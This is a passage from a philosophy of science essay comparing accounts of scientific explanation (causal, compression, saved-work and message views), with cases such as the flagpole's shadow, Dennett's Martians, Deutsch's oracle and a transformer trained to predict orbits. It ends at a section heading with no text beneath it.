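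The speaker in Harding and colleagues' examples always knows the answer. That is reasonable when Alice is explaining her own tan, but scientists usually start looking for an explanation when nobody has one. Harding and colleagues propose that a scientist working alone is trying to become able to answer a why-question from a hypothetical listener with similar goals. This describes the scientist's aim, but their model's cost term covers only the effort of producing and processing a message. A model of scientific explanation would also need a term for the effort of finding the answer.

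## Explanation as a relation in the world, whoever asks

On the worldly view, causes, laws or other kinds of dependence determine what explains what, and human limits affect only how people find explanations and pass them on. Low air pressure, for instance, explained rain long before anyone asked about it. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of the philosopher Michael Strevens's 2008 book *Depth* quotes him as treating an explanation as "something out in the world, a set of facts to be discovered".

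Strevens accepts that philosophers need to know something about how scientists communicate. But in a passage that Harding and colleagues quote, he compares this need to an astronomer's interest in atmospheric distortion, which she studies to see the stars more clearly. Tycho, for example, corrected his observations for the bending of starlight in the air, but he learned nothing from this about what moved the planets.

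The worldly view makes it easy to see how people can be wrong about explanations. Kepler's account of the orbits in terms of solar magnetism was easy to state and may have left some readers less puzzled. But it didn't explain the orbits, because gravity was steering the planets, not magnetism, although nobody knew that yet.

### What the relation might be

Wesley Salmon first looked for the relation in statistics. In a population *A*, an attribute *C* is *statistically relevant* to another attribute *B* if

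$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A).$$

To explain why someone has *B*, one divides the population into groups with different probabilities of *B* until no further attribute changes the probability within any group, then says which group the person is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Salmon's example of quick recovery from a streptococcal infection. There are four combinations of patients, depending on whether they had penicillin and whether their strain is resistant to it. If nothing else affects the probability of quick recovery, these form only two groups: patients who had penicillin for a non-resistant strain, and everyone else.

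Statistical relevance runs in both directions, however. If penicillin makes recovery more likely, learning that a patient recovered makes it more likely that she had penicillin. Salmon later turned to causal processes, which he distinguished by their ability to carry a mark. Suppose a rotating lamp in the middle of a round room throws a spot of light that travels along the wall. Red glass placed in the beam near the lamp colours the light all the way to the wall, so the beam is a causal process. Red glass held against one part of the wall colours the spot only as it passes, so the moving spot is not a causal process. Its earlier positions don't explain its later ones, even though anyone could predict the later ones from them.

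Strevens starts with everything that causally influenced an event and asks what made a difference to it. When a ball breaks a window, Mars pulls very slightly on the ball. We can remove Mars from the description and still derive that the window broke, so Mars is not part of the explanation. We can also replace the ball's exact weight with "heavy enough". The resulting explanation is shorter than the full causal story and applies to more broken windows. Good explanations may therefore tend to be short and general because they leave out whatever made no difference, rather than because anyone needed to save time or memory, which would challenge accounts based on economy.

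The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets Strevens's account beside two other families, one based on mechanisms and one on interventions. James Woodward, the best-known defender of the interventionist approach, holds that an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different, in particular if someone had changed one thing without disturbing the rest. People need not be able to make the change. For example, Newton's explanation of the tides implies that the Moon's tidal pull would be eight times as strong if the Moon were half as far away.

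Hitchcock and Woodward, in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, contrast deep explanations, such as Newton's, with shallow ones, such as "the salt dissolved because someone put it in water". For Woodward, the main difference is the range of what-if questions each can answer. From the salt explanation, we learn little more than that the salt would not have dissolved if it had stayed dry. This view is close to the saved-work view, which also values explanations that apply to many questions, but Woodward counts an answer whether or not anybody will ever want it.

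### The flagpole and its shadow

When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* on level ground, where

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad h = s \tan\theta.$$

With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 17.3-metre shadow. We can deduce either length from the other using the angle and the laws of optics, so both deductions meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an explanation. Yet only the deduction of the shadow's length is an explanation. Salmon attributed this difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse.

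Accounts based on economy cannot tell the two derivations apart by the calculations alone, since each takes one tangent and one multiplication or division. In practice, working out the height from the shadow probably saves more effort, because a surveyor can measure a shadow without climbing anything. Compression doesn't separate them either, since each length can be recovered from the other and the angle. And "because the pole is 10 metres high" is no briefer than "because the shadow is 17.3 metres long".

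The best reply for the saved-work view is that later questions include questions about changes. The table compares two people who use the same equation but disagree about whether the height determines the shadow or the shadow determines the height.

| Change | Prediction if height determines shadow | Prediction if shadow determines height | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone saws the pole down to 5 metres | Shadow shrinks to 8.7 metres | Shadow stays at 17.3 metres | Shadow shrinks to 8.7 metres |
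| The sun climbs to 45 degrees | Shadow shrinks to 10 metres | Pole grows to 17.3 metres | Shadow shrinks to 10 metres |
| A floodlight removes the outer half of the shadow | Pole stays at 10 metres | Pole shrinks to 5 metres | Pole stays at 10 metres |

The first person is right every time, with no more arithmetic than the second, so causal information lets people answer more questions for the same effort. The reply also applies to Douglas's barometer, since someone who thought that falling barometers explained rain might try to prevent rain by holding the needle still.

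This is a good account of why limited agents want to know about causes, but it is less convincing about what makes the height the explanation. The last column of the table comes out as it does because poles produce shadows, as the worldly view holds. The number of later questions also varies from person to person. A surveyor who will only ever calculate heights from shadows has no use for predictions about sawing or floodlights, but even for her the shadow doesn't explain the height. Supporters could count every question anyone might ask, including those nobody ever will, but they would then have more or less adopted Woodward's account.

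Defenders of the compression view have a more modest reply. Suppose we record one pole's shadow every hour. The simplest description gives the pole's height once and divides it by the tangent of the sun's elevation at each hour. A description that starts from the nine o'clock shadow needs just as many measurements, but its formula also has to multiply by the nine o'clock tangent. The description that uses the height is therefore shorter by a few symbols, but that difference seems too small to separate explaining from not explaining.

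The message view gets the direction right only through Harding and colleagues' added requirement that an explanation cite a cause.

### Birth control pills and hexed salt

Salmon's case of the man on birth control pills began as another objection to Hempel. Every man who regularly takes the pills fails to become pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so he fails to become pregnant. This deduction seems to meet Hempel's conditions too. Henry Kyburg had earlier given the example of table salt that a witch has hexed with a touch of her wand. All such salt dissolves in water, but the hex is irrelevant to its dissolving.

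Accounts based on economy do better here than with the flagpole. "No man becomes pregnant" is shorter than the rule about pills, covers more people, and requires checking one fact about Jones instead of two, so it is better for both compression and saved work. Salmon's statistical account excludes the pills in a similar way. He puts all men in one group, because their probability of becoming pregnant is zero whether or not they take the pills, and divides women into those who take them and those who don't. This leaves three groups instead of four. Salmon merged the men because the pills are irrelevant to them, but merging them also shortens the description.

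The reply works only if both rules are equally available. Suppose a pharmacy's computer system selects which customers receive leaflets about pregnancy. Its records show which customers take the pills but not which are men. The system can already infer that Jones doesn't need a leaflet, and adding everyone's sex to the records might take more work than it would ever save. Relying on the pills is the easiest way for this system to get the right answer about Jones, but the pills aren't the reason he isn't pregnant.

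On the message view, the pills can pass Gärdenfors's test of reducing surprise, and it again takes the requirement about causes to exclude them.

Together, the two cases make it hard to define explanation by economy alone. They are a weaker objection to the claim that economy determines when an explanation is worth having. Someone can accept that the pole's height explains the length of its shadow regardless of anyone's interests, and still think that few people need to know that explanation.

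### Explanations without an audience

On the worldly view, it is hard to say how a sentence, diagram or set of equations can be an explanation. One common answer is that it gives information about the explanatory facts. David Lewis wrote in 1986 that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. Peter Railton imagined an *ideal explanatory text* containing every cause and law relevant to an event, and held that real explanations give information about parts of it.

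The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises objections to Railton's proposal. By his standard, the statement "the ideal text is more than 100 words long" gives explanatory information about a radioactive decay, as Railton recognised. For an event in economics, the ideal text might describe every particle involved, which would make it intractable and full of irrelevant detail, so it is unclear why economists should judge their explanations by how much of that text they convey. Most people who understand how a knee tipped over an inkwell don't know what the ideal text contains, so the text can't be what gives them their understanding.

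Povich, in *Information and Explanation*, describes a further problem. He thinks three claims are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. An explanation conveys information.
2. How much information something conveys depends on what the person receiving it already knows.
3. Some models are explanations without being explanations to anyone in particular.

His example for the third claim is the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for how a nerve cell produces an electrical impulse. When neuroscientists say the model explains the impulse, they don't mean that it explains the impulse to Lopez or to a certain class of undergraduates.

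Povich illustrates the second claim with a shell game from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A peanut is under one of four shells. Alice knows it isn't under the first two, but Bob doesn't. They both see someone turn over the third shell, which is empty. Alice's two possibilities become one, so she receives log₂(2/1) = 1 bit of information and knows where the peanut is. Bob's four possibilities become three, so he receives log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, and still has to guess. If explanations work like this, it seems that a model can explain something only relative to a particular person.

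Povich's answer is to keep the relativity but change what information is relative to. Let *K* be a body of knowledge, *M* the content of a model, and *R* some but not all of the possible causal histories of the explanandum. The model explains relative to *K* when, for some such *R*,

$$P(R \mid M, K) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(R \mid K) < 1.$$

The model rules out causal histories that *K* alone left open. For an explanation to Bob, *K* is what Bob knows, and for an explanation without qualification, it is everything the scientific community currently knows except the model itself. Without that exception, a model would stop being an explanation as soon as scientists accepted it. In Povich's weaker version, the model only has to make *R* more probable.

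Povich excludes the barometer by restricting the condition to information about causes. Learning that the storm and the barometer's fall have a common cause is a little explanatory, because it rules out any cause of the storm that would not also move the barometer.

Povich accepts that, on his account, the Hodgkin–Huxley model would not have been an explanation in the Middle Ages, since nobody then could have learned anything from it. He could avoid this result by letting *K* contain every truth, or everything scientists will know when inquiry ends. But then a model could be explanatory even if nobody today could learn anything from it, which he thinks is worse.

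Supporters of the worldly view may object that Povich concedes too much. Nerve impulses had the same causes in medieval times as they do now, so those causes explained them then too. Povich can agree, because his claim is about models, not causes. But on his account, whether a model explains depends on what a limited agent, the scientific community, knows. Oddly, his condition also means that an old model stops explaining once scientists develop a more detailed model that implies everything in it, because the old model then rules out nothing that the rest of science leaves open. Removing the newer model from *K* as well might solve this, but Povich would then need a rule for how much to remove.

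### Which facts call for explanation

Even if facts about the world determine what explains what, they may not determine which facts we should try to explain. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that regularities need explaining most. In *The Architecture of Theories* (1891), he wrote, "Law is par excellence the thing that wants a reason." He gave the example of a coin. If it lands sometimes heads and sometimes tails, no particular explanation is needed, but if it lands heads every time, we want to know how that happened.

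Part of Peirce's argument concerned how long research would take, although his claim sounds like one about facts, whoever is asking. Physicists in his day were trying to guess the laws governing atoms. He estimated that testing each theory would occupy the world's mathematical physicists for about half a century, and that there might be trillions of possible theories. Testing a trillion of them would take 50 trillion years. Peirce thought physicists needed to know why laws take the forms they do, so they could tell which guesses to try first. His own answer was that the laws had evolved and were therefore not quite exact, but few physicists have accepted it.

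Peirce also connected explanation with surprise, which depends on what a person expects. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), he said that the purpose of induction is to form habits of thinking that keep events from surprising us. When something does surprise us, he thought, we look for a hypothesis that reconciles it with our earlier experience. Regularity and surprise can therefore give different answers about whether a fact needs explaining. For example, the fall of dropped objects is as regular a fact as any, but it no longer surprises most people.

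In *Calling for Explanation*, Baras (2022) distinguishes five things people may mean when they say a fact calls for explanation. The fact may make people curious, or it may be fitting to be curious about it. They may lack an explanation, or have reason to look for one. Or they may have reason to believe the fact has a special kind of explanation, and therefore to doubt any theory on which it is a coincidence. Baras is mostly interested in this last sense, because philosophers use it to argue for conclusions as large as the existence of God or many universes.

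People who mix up these senses can argue without disagreeing. The philosophers Huw Price and Craig Callender have long disputed whether physicists need to explain why the early universe had such low entropy (roughly, so little disorder). Both could be right because, as Baras observes, Price mainly argues that physicists lack an explanation and should look for one, whereas Callender argues that a theory isn't necessarily worse for leaving such a fact unexplained.

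Low probability does not make a fact call for explanation. Suppose someone tosses a coin 97 times and it alternates perfectly between heads and tails. The chance of that exact sequence is 1 in 2⁹⁷, the same as for any particular jumbled sequence. Jumbled sequences have explanations too, since one could explain each toss by the coin's speed and position as it left the hand. But such an explanation would just be a long list of separate causes, and the sequence would still be a coincidence.

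Another of Baras's examples shows that compression is not enough for an agent-independent test of what calls for explanation, even though the alternating sequence has a short description and the jumbled one almost certainly doesn't. A die rolled 20 times lands 42321261124654416224, which seems to need no special explanation. But if Baras had written those digits in his notebook a few minutes before, the result would call for explanation, at least for someone who knew about the notebook. Supporters of a compression test could reply that the fact in need of explanation is the match between the notebook and the die, which does shorten the description of the two together. Baras accepts that the match is a different fact, but he points out that even a die landing 123456123456 might not call for explanation if the observer had no idea how dice normally fall. He concludes that whether a fact calls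 for explanation depends on an agent's evidence, and perhaps on their cognitive capacities.

By the end of the book, Baras argues that no single property makes facts call for explanation. People can rely on ordinary reasoning about probability and their knowledge from experience. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody has rigged the coin to alternate. After 97 alternating tosses, rigging is more than 10²² times as likely as chance. No comparably plausible story predicts the jumbled sequence, so you have no similar reason to doubt that it arose by chance.

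Bhogal (2024), in a review also titled *Calling for Explanation*, is not convinced. His main example is the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has almost exactly the same temperature, 2.725 degrees above absolute zero, in every direction. Some of the regions it comes from are so far apart that, on the older version of the Big Bang theory, they could never have affected each other. That theory could account for the uniformity only by assuming very particular starting conditions. Cosmologists found this unsatisfying, which was a major reason they developed the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. Bhogal points out that they would not have been dissatisfied if the temperatures had looked random.

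Baras would say people have learned from experience that simple patterns often have causes. Bhogal replies that this may be circular, since scientists inferred those causes partly because they were already unwilling to accept striking patterns as coincidences. He also mentions a case that Baras admits he can't fully account for, in which physicists find the same beautiful poem on every subatomic particle. Nobody has relevant experience of that, but anyone would want an explanation.

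Bhogal's objection is serious, but it doesn't show that facts call for explanation regardless of the agent. The uniform temperature was a problem for cosmologists because they knew how fast light travels and how far apart the regions were. An astronomer who knew neither could have found the uniformity natural, like the even temperature of a cup of tea that has stood for a while.

### Explanation as valuable in itself

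Strevens rejects the idea that explanations are worth having only because they are useful, though the worldly view as described so far is compatible with it. In a passage that Lombrozo quotes, he writes that if science provides anything of intrinsic value, it is explanation, whereas prediction and control are merely useful. Hempel had stressed the predictive value of explanation in 1948, but in 1962 he wrote that science has two basic motives, the desire to predict and control events and "man's insatiable intellectual curiosity".

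This fits much of what people want to know. An asteroid impact helps to explain why the dinosaurs died out, and millions of people are interested in it who will never use it to predict anything. In terms of the break-even inequality, we could add a value *v* for simply having the explanation, measured in the same units as the work:

$$n\,(c_0 - c_1) + v > F.$$

An explanation can then be worth finding even if nobody ever uses it to answer another question (*n* = 0). But there is no obvious way to measure *v*, and if we can make it as large as we like, the inequality will justify any search.

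Defenders of the saved-work account can try to explain why *v* seems greater than zero. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that the ability to explain is valuable because it lets organisms adapt to situations before they arise. If so, creatures that enjoyed finding explanations may have done better than those that didn't, even though many of the explanations they found were useless. Lombrozo likewise thinks psychology can show why explanations feel like ends in themselves even though their value is practical.

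This weakens the argument from how explanations feel, but it doesn't show that Strevens is wrong. People may have come to value friendship because friends help one another survive, but few would conclude that friends are valuable only for that help.

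## Would perfect prediction or unlimited computing make explanation unnecessary?

The four positions disagree most clearly about beings without human limits. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object, and can calculate the entire past and future from them. The physicist David Deutsch imagined a machine, which he called an oracle, that correctly predicts the outcome of any experiment but never gives a reason.

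Laplace's being calculates from laws, so by Hempel and Oppenheim's standard each of its predictions comes with an explanation. It uses physics but doesn't need psychology, economics or tables of the planets. The owner of Deutsch's oracle doesn't need to know any laws and can get as many answers as they like, but only to questions a human could think of.

| Position | Laplace's being | Owner of the oracle | What would count against the position |
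|---|---|---|---|
| Saved work | Needs no explanations beyond its basic laws, because calculating costs it nothing | Needs explanations as long as choosing and asking questions takes time | An agent that gets every answer for free but still does worse without explanations |
| Compression | Needs no short descriptions if its memory is unlimited too | Has no explanation until they find a shorter description of the answers | Facts whose shortest description leaves out what explains them |
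| Message | Needs no explanations itself, but may give them to others | May still need someone to supply a reason | Someone who lacks nothing a speaker could tell them, but still needs an explanation |
| Worldly | May miss explanations even though its predictions are perfect | Has predictions, which are not explanations | Nothing being left to know once every prediction is available, including predictions about what would have happened |

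### What Dennett's Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a version of Laplace's being as an objection to Daniel Dennett's account of belief. Dennett held that to have beliefs is to behave in ways others can reliably predict by assuming one has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict people's behaviour particle by particle. They could work out days ahead what ink marks would record the closing level of the Dow Jones index, without knowing what a broker or a share is. If they don't need to assume that people have beliefs, perhaps people have beliefs only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

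In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have used other words, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the market would have carried on in the same way. Martians who don't notice this have missed a fact about the market, even though all their predictions are correct.

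The Martians could discover this fact by calculating what would follow if the broker's fingers moved differently, then doing the same for every other variation. With unlimited computing, they could answer all of Woodward's what-if questions this way. The phrase "an order for 500 shares" is a short way to say which variations make no difference. So the worldly view is right that a being could predict perfectly what will happen without having the explanation, but unlimited computing would let it find the explanation if it looked.

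The Martians' reason for looking is less clear. Dennett imagines one of them in a predicting contest with a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate details such as the car slowing at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success would seem like magic to the Martian, who would have good reason to be curious. But he had already predicted the car and the bottle, so learning the human's method would not improve his prediction.

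Dennett admits that this story has a flaw, because the Martian makes a bet with the human and so must already think of the human as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett argues that any beings who theorise and communicate have to think of themselves this way. If so, Laplace's being would need the idea of belief as soon as it had someone to talk to, which fits the message view. It would not need the idea if it never communicated.

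### Patterns that exist whether or not anyone uses them

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a more exact account of what the Martians miss. He proposed that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing them item by item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His first example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A computer then flips some of the dots at random.

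A plain list of the dots takes 900 bits. Suppose describing the bars takes 60 bits and giving the position of one flipped dot takes 10. If the computer flips nine dots, the bars and the exceptions together take 150 bits. If it flips a quarter of them, listing all 225 exceptions this way takes 2,250 bits, far more than the plain list. But a code that takes advantage of exceptions being in the minority needs only about 730 bits for them, and 790 in total. Someone who knew only the first code would wrongly conclude that there was no pattern.

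By this definition, the patterns exist for Laplace's being too, but it doesn't need to use them because it can work directly from the plain list.

Dennett also uses the Game of Life, in which gliders and similar objects could in principle form a general-purpose computer that plays chess. He estimates that predicting its next move from the Game of Life's rules would require updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. At a billion cell updates a second, 3 trillion cells and 300,000 steps would take about 29 years. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could instead predict the move by looking for a good one.

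The quicker method can give wrong predictions, because the chess program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine. Applying the rules cell by cell takes more work but is never wrong. If that extra work is no burden, there is no reason to risk the errors, so the saved-work view seems right here that Laplace's being doesn't need the quicker method.

The time it takes to calculate can determine which of two real patterns is better to use. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, while Brown uses a complicated one with few. Suppose they place even-money one-dollar bets. Jones works out ten an hour and wins 70 percent, so he makes four dollars an hour on average. Brown wins 95 percent but works out only three an hour, so he makes $2.70. If both could calculate instantly, Brown's pattern would be better.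 Both patterns are in the data however much computing is available, which affects only which one is worth using.

### Laws that are easy to calculate with

Some philosophers think that ease of calculation helps determine what the laws of nature are. They start from David Lewis's account, which compares ways of organising all the facts about the world into a deductive system. A deductive system is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. It is *strong* if it rules out many possibilities, and *simple* if its axioms are few and short. On Lewis's account, the laws are whatever follows from every true system with the best balance of strength and simplicity.

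Wilhelm (2022), in *Tractability and Laws*, adds a third quality, *calculational tractability*, which is how useful a system is for the calculations scientists want to do. He distinguishes it from simplicity because a theory can be simple but useless for calculation. For example, a theory might briefly state that the digits of a certain unimaginably large number encode the motions of all particles, but extracting any of those motions would take eons.

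Wilhelm illustrates his proposal with a tiny universe. Space is a row of points, and the only object is a sphere that jumps two points to the right at each tick of time. One system lists where the sphere is at every time. The other has a single axiom, that the sphere moves two points per tick, so doubling the time gives the distance it has moved. Doubling a binary number only requires adding a 0 at the end, so 101 (five) becomes 1010 (ten). A machine can do this in *n* + 1 steps for a time *n* digits long, or 21 steps for a 20-digit time. A machine that had to read through a million entries in the list could need more than 20 million steps.

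The list is stronger because it rules out every history except the actual one, but the axiom is simpler. Wilhelm thinks the two systems may therefore tie on Lewis's account, in which case it might not be a law that the sphere moves two points per tick. If ease of calculation also counts, the system with the axiom is better.

Wilhelm says his account solves two problems with Lewis's. The first is that anyone can make a system extremely simple by inventing a word. If "F" applies to all the things in any world where exactly the actual facts hold, and to nothing else, then the single axiom "everything is F" rules out every other possibility. Every true generalisation follows from it and so counts as a law, including that everyone on the 1964 Greensbury school board was bald. Lewis avoided this by allowing only words for "perfectly natural" properties, roughly those that mark the most basic divisions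 in nature. Wilhelm doesn't need this restriction, because it is nearly impossible to calculate anything from "everything is F".

The second problem is that Lewis's account could treat a fact about how the universe happens to be arranged, such as the exact number of particles, as a law. Adding that number to Newton's laws makes the system only slightly less simple but rules out far more possibilities. Yet it seems wrong to call the number a law, and physicists couldn't use the expanded system to calculate what a universe of only ten particles would do. Wilhelm considers a system more useful if it leaves more quantities of this kind free to vary, so he prefers Newton's laws without the added number.

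Wilhelm says the laws don't depend on who is calculating. He measures ease of calculation partly by the number of steps the most efficient possible machine would need in the worst case, and that number is the same for humans and Martians.

But this shows only that the measure is objective. The account also has to say how much ease of calculation matters compared with strength and simplicity. A being that could calculate anything instantly would have no reason to give ease of calculation any weight, and without that weight both problems would return. If the weight comes from what human scientists need, the laws would have been different had people been better at calculating. Sider, in *Lite Best Systems Theories*, considers defining the laws by the balance that physics departments on Earth used in 2023, and rejects this as unacceptable. Wilhelm could say that the same weight applies to everyone,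 but he would then need a reason for that weight other than usefulness to whoever is calculating.

It is also unclear whether scientists make trade-offs like this when they identify laws. *Laws of nature as results of a trade-off* (Linnemann and Michels 2024) reports that John Roberts and James Woodward have questioned it. If their doubts are justified, Wilhelm's proposal and Lewis's original both lose some support.

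Wilhelm's account is more persuasive about sciences other than physics. Malthus's law says that, other things being equal, a population of initial size *P*₀ and growth rate *r* has a size at time *t* of

$$P(t) = P_0 e^{rt}.$$

Under Malthus's law, for example, 1,000 rabbits with a growth rate of 0.1 a year become about 2,718 after ten years. The law has many exceptions, since food runs out and predators arrive, but predicting the number of rabbits from particle physics would be hopeless. Wilhelm counts it as a law largely because so many calculations depend on it. On his account, it would still be a law even though Laplace's being could follow every particle of every rabbit and would never need it.

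### Deutsch's oracle

In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch used the oracle to argue against *instrumentalism*, the view that scientific theories are only tools for making predictions. If that were true, he wrote, people with an oracle would have no use for theories except as entertainment. But suppose they wanted to build an interstellar spaceship. If they described a design and a test flight, the oracle could tell them how the ship would perform, but it couldn't come up with the design. If it predicted that the ship would explode on takeoff, they would have to work out for themselves how to prevent the explosion, and for that they would need to understand how the ship was supposed to work.

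Deutsch concluded that the oracle would replace experiments but not theories. It would save the cost of laboratories and the lives of test pilots, but people would still have to think of what to test. He added that the physical world is already such an oracle, because it gives us the result of any experiment we manage to carry out.

Deutsch also denied that a short description is enough for understanding. In his view, a memorised formula for the positions of the planets expresses no more understanding of how they move than the astronomical archives do. This directly contradicts the compression view. It is less of a problem for Queloz and Beckmann, who want a model that predicts future data, but the formula also predicts future data.

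### Searching for a design with the oracle

Deutsch says the oracle couldn't design a better mousetrap, for example, but one could reply that its owner would find a design by asking enough questions. Suppose a mousetrap involves ten choices, such as the bait and the strength of the spring, with ten options for each. An owner who could ask a million questions a second could test all ten billion possible designs in less than three hours. The table shows how the time changes with the number of choices.

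| Choices, with ten options each | Possible designs | Time to test all of them at a million a second | Tests needed to try every change to one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 45 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 90 |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 3.2 million years | 180 |

The last column shows a method that takes less work. The owner starts with any design, tries every design that differs from it in one choice, keeps the best, and repeats. This finds the best design quickly if each choice can be improved independently of the others. It doesn't help if a design works only when every choice is right, as with the lock with 100 switches, because no single change shows progress. Knowing how mousetraps work would help the owner tell which case applies.

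Someone also has to list the options to be searched. A search over springs and baits will never find a trap that works in a completely different way. An owner with unlimited time could avoid making this list by testing every possible description in the oracle's language. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible descriptions of 1,000 characters. The owner would then need to understand only what they wanted, such as a device that catches mice without hurting people, and how to describe it to the oracle.

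The owner could deal with the exploding spaceship in a similar way. If it has 1,000 parts and a spare design for each, 1,000 questions to the oracle will show whether replacing any one part prevents the explosion. Checking every pair takes 499,500 questions, and checking every set of three takes about 166 million. If replacing a valve works, for example, the owner learns that the ship would not have exploded with a different valve. On Woodward's account, that is already part of a causal explanation. So when the oracle helps the owner find out how to prevent the explosion, it also helps them find an explanation.

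So Deutsch's argument works for people, who can't ask 10¹⁴⁷⁷ questions, but it doesn't show that an owner with no limits would need explanations to build things. He also relies on limits when he discusses the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. Nobody tests this theory, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work, and nobody has the time or resources to test the infinitely many others like it. This is a good reason for limited agents to prefer theories that explain, and it is very close to Peirce's argument about the trillions of possible theories of the atom. It wouldn't apply to an agent with unlimited time and resources for testing.

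Deutsch could still say that someone who found a working spaceship by blind search wouldn't understand it. That seems true, and it matters if understanding the world is valuable in itself, as Deutsch and Strevens believe. But this differs from Deutsch's practical claim that nobody could build the ship without understanding it.

### A network that predicts orbits

Systems that learn to predict from data resemble imperfect oracles, because their predictions can be accurate even when no reasons accompany them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's mechanics.

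They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of each star and its planets at intervals of either a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict the next position in each sequence. The model had 109 million adjustable numbers. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

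Vafa and colleagues gave the network a little extra training on new tasks and looked at how it generalised, to find out what it had already learned. They call this an *inductive bias probe*. Many different rules fit a small amount of data, so the one a network ends up following shows which kinds of rule it tends towards. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should make similar predictions for two orbits with similar masses, relative positions and relative velocities. This network often made different predictions for very similar cases and similar predictions for very different ones.

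They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a star of mass *m*₂ at a distance *r* is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where *G* is a constant. The network's predictions were poor, even for our own solar system, where the researchers had given it 1 percent of the true forces as examples. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five different samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, and none of them resembled Newton's law. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), for example. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a comparison model, the same method recovered Newton's law for every sample.

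The test of forces may be somewhat unfair to the network, because the recorded positions contained less information about forces than one might expect. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does. The star's slight movement could reveal the planet's mass, but the researchers rounded all positions to the nearest 0.014 of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Jupiter moves the Sun by only about a third of that. Gravity also bends the Earth's path by only about one rounding step from one week to the next. But this can't fully explain the result, since the positions did show how far each planet was from its star, and three of the five formulas don't include that distance.

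The result also doesn't show that learning systems in general can't find such laws. In a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, which Vafa and colleagues mention, a different kind of network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits after the researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. The network Vafa and colleagues tested was also tiny compared with the largest ones in use in 2026.

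On the saved-work view, the failure isn't surprising, because the researchers trained the network to answer only one kind of question, and it gained nothing from learning a law that would also help with others. Kepler's laws were similarly good for predicting orbits but of little use for anything else. The view would be less plausible if networks that had learned a law did no better on new tasks than networks that hadn't.

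Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and then on new tasks that depended on the state of the board, such as predicting which player had more tiles. The networks that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better on these tasks, but none relied on the board consistently. When the researchers trained networks to reproduce the whole board, the predicted board often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had apparently learned just enough about the board to predict which moves could come next, which was what their original training required.

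The orbit network is a harder case for the compression view. Its training data contain 20 billion coordinates at about 12.8 bits each, or about 256 billion bits in total. At 16 bits per adjustable number, the network takes up about 1.7 billion bits, less than 1 percent as much. Since it also predicts positions very accurately, it almost certainly compresses the data a great deal. Newton's laws and the starting conditions would compress the data much further, so a supporter of the view can say that the network has only a poor explanation, while Deutsch would say it has none.

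### Weather forecasts

Deutsch allowed that a machine that only predicts might be almost good enough for weather forecasting if its forecasts were complete and perfect. Real forecasts aren't, so people use explanations to fill the gaps. For example, Deutsch would take more precautions against wind forecast for tomorrow if the cause were a distant hurricane rather than a nearby area of high pressure.

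In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model every day alongside its physics-based model. The learned model makes its predictions from patterns in several decades of past weather and has no equations for air pressure or heat. The Centre reported that it was more accurate than the physics-based model on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used far less computing.

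This is some evidence against the idea that accurate prediction requires an explicit theory. But the learned model still depends on physics. Nobody measured the past weather at every point on the globe, so the Centre had filled the gaps in its records with a physics-based model, and it trained the learned model on those records. The learned model also starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather.

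On the saved-work view, forecasters should rely on learned models for everyday questions, and on physical theory for questions that can't be answered from past weather, such as how storms would behave in a much warmer climate. If learned models turned out to be just as reliable for climates unlike any in their training data, forecasters would need physical theory less, which would weaken one of the view's main reasons for valuing explanations. On the worldly view, tomorrow's wind would still have the same cause, whichever model had predicted it.

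### Proofs that a computer has checked

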